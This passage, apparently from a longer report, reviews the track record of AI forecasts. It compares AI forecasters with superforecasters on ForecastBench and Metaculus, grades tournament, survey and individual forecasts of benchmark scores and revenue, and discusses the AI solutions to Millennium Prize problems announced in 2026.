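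A downward correction for the bias in technology forecasts will not suit every AI question. LEAP's experts, for example, expected too little progress on the programming test. A crowd might overestimate the chance that a product launches by June and still underestimate next year's test scores.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on dataset questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was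 ahead on market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between two sets of questions. The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Critics object that the market questions can reward copying. The AI systems can see the market's current price, and one that repeats it will score well without any forecasting skill. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same problem and adds that some market questions, such as whether July will be the warmest on record, are exercises in looking up data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because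 it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI on the same questions in the same season. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people won. The figures come from *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

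| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

(The last interval is an approximation based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

The bots caught up within about a year, although the summer result is also consistent with a moderate lead for either side. The best individual forecasters are still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, people took the top four places and six of the top ten. In the spring, they had taken nine of the top ten.

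The summer results also show the limits of averaging. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Adding forecasters helps when their errors are independent, but adding weak forecasters with shared errors makes the average less accurate.

A high rank on an open leaderboard can be misleading. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 people answered most of the questions, and among them the bot would also have ranked 33rd, which is below the middle. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has now changed his mind.

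### From short questions to long ones

Looking up how often similar events have happened, noticing vague wording and avoiding unjustified certainty should help with long-range questions as well as short-range ones. But much of the skill on short-range questions is knowing how things usually go and how quickly they change. A ten-year AI forecast depends mainly on whether the usual rate of change will continue, and there are few similar cases to count.

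Superforecasters have so far shown no clear advantage over experts. Their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts', a small difference given that the experts' middle range covers 26 years. In the 2025 trial, the two groups disagreed widely about extreme events, but none of those long-range forecasts has resolved, so nobody can say which group was right.

Testing forecasting skill directly would take very many questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%, and the true chance is 70%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01, and researchers would need about 660 independent questions to detect that difference reliably. A bot can answer that many short-term questions in a season, but nobody has that many independent ten-year questions about AI.

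Researchers cannot easily run the test on the past, either. If they asked a model in 2026 to forecast that year as if it were 2016, its training data would probably include the outcome. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid this problem, but it would forecast much less well unless someone found a way to train a strong model on so little text. AI forecasters are also trained on the same arguments about AI timelines that human experts read, so agreement between the two may add little independent evidence.

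The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is that they cost little enough to answer thousands of questions again every day. Researchers could divide a long forecast into steps. For example, they could estimate how likely agents are to complete month-long research projects by the end of 2027, and then how likely a threefold acceleration is if they do. AI forecasters could keep the first estimate up to date, and researchers could check it against the outcome within about a year. The second estimate would still depend on judgement that no one has been able to score.

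## The record of forecasts up to three years ahead

Many forecasts of AI progress over one to three years can now be checked against results. An early set came from Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who in August 2021 paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, they expected about 13%, but a Google model scored 50%. Their forecast was also about ten points too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. But models improved less than the forecasters expected at recognising images that someone had altered to fool them.

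### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a five-month tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

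The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
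| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, far better than either group. The Brier scores understate how much the two groups' Olympiad forecasts differed. Superforecasters gave a gold-level result a 1-in-43 chance and experts gave it a 1-in-12 chance, but low probabilities all get similar Brier scores when the event happens.

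All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities right, the chance of all four results occurring together would have been about 1 in 32,000. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out and two years before the first reasoning models. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, and in 2022 no AI had come close to an Olympiad medal, which may be why they were further off than the experts.

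Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

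Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold, because in 2022 there was no series of AI medal scores to extend.

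Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did not beat the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula. A median helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If an event doesn't happen, for example, forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80% have an average Brier score of 0.25, while their median scores 0.09. On the AI questions, most people's forecasts were too low, so the median was too low as well.

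The Institute also found that every correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about the risks to humanity by 2100 was close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions on such varied subjects are too few to rank individual forecasters precisely. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

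### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey did.

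Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below shows the rise the median respondent expected divided by the actual rise.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
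| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the code that the agent starts with and 1 is a strong expert solution.)

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast looks more precise than it was, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model shortly after the survey opened. That score accounted for more than half of the rise, and some respondents knew about it when they answered.

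On Cybench, some respondents emphasised how hard the test was instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually rise quickly until they level off at around 90%. Epoch agrees with both of these arguments and can't fully explain why the best score stopped at 81%.

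Respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would give about $22 billion. The outdated starting point therefore explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold from the correct figure.

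By contrast, the median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models. They put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many respondents doubted that models could devise truly new threats in the last category, but OpenAI's rules also allowed a higher rating if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training.

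Epoch concludes that the forecasts were mostly right about tests and mixed on risks and real-world effects. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because revenue has no maximum, unlike test scores. By the measure in the table, respondents foresaw only 44% of the rise in revenue, less than for any test. But companies' revenue tends to grow by multiples, and respondents expected 1.8 of the 2.7 doublings that occurred. That is 66%, between the figures for Cybench and OSWorld. Respondents also had less data on revenue to extrapolate from, and Epoch recommends collecting more on real-world effects.

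Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, and Cotra predicted $17 billion in combined revenue for three well-known companies. Even a very good forecaster was wrong about revenue by almost half, only a year ahead.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts for the end of the year. Three of them concern quantities that now have fairly recent figures:

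| Quantity | January 2026 | Median forecast | 20th–80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given | 174 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $115 billion, without xAI |

The 40-hour figure comes from Faisal's report that the best models can finish tasks of about a work-week. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at around $65 billion in September. OpenAI's was $50 billion in early October.

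All three of Cotra's medians were too low, but not badly wrong. The latest figures fall within or at the edge of Cotra's 20th–80th percentile ranges, and even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect 40% of outcomes to fall outside such ranges. On the capabilities index, the median was five points too low, which is about four months of progress at the rate Cotra assumed.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, a trend that implied a bit under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because the recent, faster trend might be real.

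By March that forecast looked too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours. METR's data included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

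If the November figure of about 40 hours is roughly right, the January forecast was less than one doubling too low and the March guess is more than one doubling too high. Going from 12 hours to 100 by December required a doubling about every three and a half months, close to METR's latest estimate of the rate, so the error probably came from the starting point. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, and GPT-5.4 scored less than half as much a month later. The comparison is loose because METR has since changed its tasks, but it suggests that Cotra overcorrected after one impressive model.

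Cotra had also chosen ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2026. Five had a chance of about 80% and five harder ones a chance of about 20%. In August Cotra scored them with help from two AI models, as Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports:

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
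| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | On track | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Arguably done |

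Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but the probabilities look accurate so far. They imply that AI will succeed at about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August, it had succeeded at about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Cotra had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

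The less likely forecasts suggest that not everything is ahead of schedule. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. That now looks very unlikely, because METR found that Anthropic still depended heavily on its researchers in the autumn.

### The expert panel's forecast

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a stricter measure than the 50% horizon in Cotra's forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

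The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. That matches METR's original doubling time, but since January METR had estimated about four months for recent models. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the experts had expected by December had already happened.

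The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings above the 3.4 hours that experts expected at the end of 2026, so their medians imply a doubling every seven months until then and roughly every three years afterwards. This difference may come from the framing of the questions, since one asked for a number of hours and the other for a year, and differences in framing also produced large gaps in AI Impacts' survey. Some experts may also have expected such a sudden slowdown. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to 8 hours by early 2027.

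### Greenblatt's reversal

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered a forecast in 2025 and raised it in 2026, explaining the reasons in detail each time. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August, Greenblatt cut this to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

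Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, but a single jump with o3 could explain the difference. Greenblatt therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

Full automation by 2029 also required several unlikely steps. Agents would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they can complete to double every 96 days. Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance. Automating research engineering would then probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three to 18 months, although faster progress could shorten both steps.

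The 170-day forecast was too slow. It implied that the horizon would grow from GPT-5's level to about 16 hours by METR's update in November 2026, or to about 24 hours using GPT-5's score on the revised tasks. The reported horizon was about 40 hours. One reader had warned against revising so much because of a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

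By April 2026 Greenblatt had almost doubled the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. Redwood Research attributes the change partly to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that beat expectations twice within a few months. Greenblatt had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, on the theory that companies had already taken the easy gains from reinforcement learning, but now expected it to be faster.

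Greenblatt's clearest mistake was to underestimate how much easy checking helps agents with large software projects. A reply to Redwood Research's post suggested that agents also do so well on these projects because the work is easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. If that is the main reason, agents will do much worse on long tasks that can't be divided this way, even with more training.

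Greenblatt's caution in 2025 was widely shared. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that AI enthusiasts had hoped training on maths and programming would also improve models at work that is harder to check, but that this mostly didn't happen as the year went on. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate still implies about tenfold growth.

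Many of these forecasters gave too much weight to the slow trend since 2019 and too little to the faster one since 2024. Todd, whose forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, identifies this as a major reason they were too low. It was a reasonable response to limited data. But because the forecasters shared this mistake, the misses by Cotra, Greenblatt, Todd and perhaps the panel are not independent evidence that people usually underestimate AI. If progress had returned to its old pace, most of these forecasts would have been too high.

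### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly: developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

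There is strong evidence that forecasts of AI test scores have been too low. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but a model reached 53% a year early.

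Todd blames some of this on thinking in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score that rose from 2% to 4% in one period is likely to rise from 10% to 20%, not 12%, in a later period of the same length.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. The autumn figures exceed $90 billion under either company's accounting method, so the dispute described earlier doesn't affect this conclusion.

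The largest miss was in mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

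Other collections of forecasts seem to show the opposite. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions by well-known and lesser-known commentators. Nine overestimated progress and one underestimated it. Someone predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

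AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, five had resolved and one had come true. The four misses included Amodei's prediction about code and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The correct prediction was that an AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad by 2025, the result superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

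### How the choice of forecasts changes the result

Taylor's and Todd's collections contain different people. A prediction that AI will replace half of all office jobs within six months gets attention, but people rarely bother to repeat a prediction that it won't. Taylor acknowledges this selection effect. Todd relies largely on panels in which everyone, including people who expect little change, answers the same questions.

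When forecasts are graded matters as much as whose forecasts are included. Suppose 100 people predict when an AI will first pass a certain exam. Twenty say 2025, thirty say 2027 and fifty say 2030 or later, and an AI passes in 2027. In January 2026, only the first twenty forecasts have reached their deadline, and all of them were wrong because they expected too much. By the end of 2027, it is clear that the fifty who said 2030 or later expected too little. A list of predictions about 2025 that is graded as soon as the year ends overrepresents forecasts that were too optimistic in the same way.

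Reviewing forecasts of a *quantity* before their deadline creates the opposite bias. Suppose one person forecasts a horizon of 3 hours for December and another forecasts 60. If a model reaches 4 hours in May, we already know the first forecast was too low, but we can't know whether the second was too high until the year is over. Todd's review, published two months before the end of 2026, included several forecasts that AI had already beaten and one for 2030 that it had nearly reached. Todd mentions that one of his own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, may turn out too high, but it can't be counted as a miss yet.

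The same forecast can also count as a small error or a complete failure, depending on the scoring rule. One commentator in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and Taylor marks this as false. Measured against OpenAI's announcement in September 2026, the forecast was about nine months too early, while the median AI researcher's date was almost 28 years too late. A company leader who predicts that something will take six months fails on the Ledger if it takes 18 months, but Todd counts this as only slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* is another intermediate case, since Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

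The longest of these records is from the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half.

A score of 48% is hard to judge without knowing how likely the events were, and the writers gave no probabilities. It would show almost perfect calibration if they thought each event had about an even chance, but serious overconfidence if they thought each had an 80% chance. They choose unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. They also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

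When the State of AI Report's predictions failed, they were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. If partly right predictions get half credit, predictions about products and company behaviour scored 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. There were only four predictions each for investment and geopolitics, so the gap could easily be chance.

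Taylor's collection and the Ledger are good evidence that bold public claims about AI tend to come true late, if at all, but poor evidence of what most informed people expected. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence of that, because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and counted every answer. Neither group overestimated AI's abilities overall. The tournament's forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress, while the survey's much more bullish respondents were about right on tests and too low on revenue.

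That supports Todd's claim for test scores and sales, but not for everything AI might do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Most of the big misses were in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check and companies can train models directly. A forecaster who responded by raising every estimate would also raise those for running a wedding or replacing office staff, where AI has not exceeded expectations.

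## The record of longer forecasts and of written scenarios

### Early predictions

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in predictions like Simon's in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They started with 257 statements about the future of AI, kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. This became the study's best-known finding, but AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the study is not good evidence that expertise makes no difference.

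Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest listeners, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

If someone keeps predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away, the predictions carry little information, even if one turns out to be right. Suppose someone says "in twenty years" in 1965, again in 1985 and again in 2005. If human-level AI arrives in 2026, the last prediction will be off by only a year, even though the person knew no more in 2005 than in 1965.

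### The milestones in the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey of AI researchers makes a better test because it asked about many smaller achievements. Its 352 respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In 2023 Alexander checked the median dates and counted six that were too early and six that were too late, with no consistent bias.

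Another check is to look only at the eleven milestones with a median date of 2023 or earlier. AI should have reached about half of them, or slightly more. It had reached five: grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, writing a school history essay and playing poker at championship level. It had not reached the other six, which included folding laundry, handling phone banking and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. This is a good result for forecasts made up to seven years ahead.

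The researchers repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. By 2023, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the new median dates. Respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would reach eight of them so early. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, met five more, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

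| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | Probably 2025 |
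| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Probably 2026 |

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. Someone who thinks "about six years" suits a moderately hard problem will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical median date moved three years later, halfway between no change, as if respondents had kept the same date, and six years, as if they had kept the same number of years.

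In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. The tasks included running a 5-kilometre race faster than any person, assembling any Lego set and writing a sorting program. These tasks have little in common, so the shared date probably reflects a preference for round numbers. Nearly half of the survey's forecasts reach their median date this month.

The last two rows of the table cover more recent results. In 2025, DeepSeek's system, described earlier, earned almost full marks on a past Putnam exam. That score is probably enough to match the top competitors, although the system did not compete alongside them. In August 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt conceded his bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. His concession is stronger evidence than an outside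 judge's opinion because the loser of a bet has an incentive to dispute the result.

These updates weaken the contrast between the two surveys. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were about 26 years too late for the Putnam and 40 years too late for publishable theorems, compared with about two and 11 years for the 2022 respondents. Alexander's 2023 check could not show these errors because neither milestone had been reached or was near its forecast date. The 2016 experts looked so good in that check partly because their worst forecasts had the most distant dates.

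### Disputes over whether AI has reached a milestone

Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and he grades two milestones inconsistently: transcribing speech in many accents as well as a person can, and building a three-dimensional model of a scene from a video. He marks both as achieved when grading the 2016 dates but not when grading the 2022 dates. Without them, the number of milestones that arrived earlier than the 2016 medians falls from six to four.

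Much of the difficulty in scoring these forecasts comes from their wording. "As well as a human" does not specify which human, which languages, or how many errors are allowed. A lenient judge could have rated the translation systems of 2023 equal to a fluent amateur, while a strict one could have pointed to a rare language in which they failed. If a judge had accepted translation and one other of the six missed milestones, the 2016 experts' score would have risen from 5 to 7 out of 11.

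Other milestones describe events that nobody arranges. No one has entered a computer in the World Series of Poker, so three judges had to decide whether the program Pluribus had met the milestone by beating professionals, including a former champion, in 2019. They agreed that it had. The Angry Birds milestone may have gone unmet for so long either because AI could not do it or because few companies were trying.

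### Watching a forecast move

A long forecast can also show signs of error before its date arrives. Forecasters should revise a forecast when they learn something new, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the revision, because if they expect to lower the forecast next month, they should lower it now.

Metaculus has a question about when an AI will pass a set of tests that includes a school-leaving exam, video games and a long conversation in which it must seem human. According to Alexander, the crowd's forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. In spring 2022 it dropped again, further than before. Several forecasters attributed this drop to a Google paper showing that larger models kept improving as expected. One of them said the results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty.

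That is a fair reason for a small change, but not for one of a decade or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own forecast dates were already early, offered another explanation, that striking news prompts people to think the question through again. If so, some of the change reflects how rarely people had thought about it before. The crowd did better on questions with close deadlines. In a comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, its forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, although by less on the 56 about AI.

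### The Millennium Prize question

The clearest case of an event arriving well before its forecast date is in mathematics. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median answers of 277 experts: 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

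People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2030 was

$$1 - e^{-5.3/25} \approx 19\%$$

The experts therefore gave AI about the same chance of success that mathematicians as a whole would have had at their past pace. AI systems had never solved a problem of this kind, so this was already a bold forecast.

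OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of them on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with the speed becoming infinite somewhere in the fluid. An internal model proved that they can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that an OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

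The second solution came ten weeks later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) notes that he found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean's main library and their colleagues certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code. They also confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independently written checkers.

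If the panel's question resolves yes for all three deadlines, the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. A single event in September 2026 decided all three scores, so they are not independent results.

It is less clear that all three should resolve yes. Some panellists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. If AI "solves" a problem only when the prize is awarded, the 2027 forecast must resolve no, and its score improves from 0.81 to 0.01. The panellists also disagreed about what "substantially assist" means. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months. OpenAI's agents worked with far less guidance, but Quanta Magazine reports that they relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,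 two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years.

The wording matters even more for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. When it had 17 forecasters, their median was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge contributed to it. The Navier–Stokes proof may qualify once a journal publishes it. Metaculus also asked when anyone at all would solve the next problem. The 61 forecasters' median, as given on the page for a related question by isinlor (2020), was September 2031, which was five years too late.

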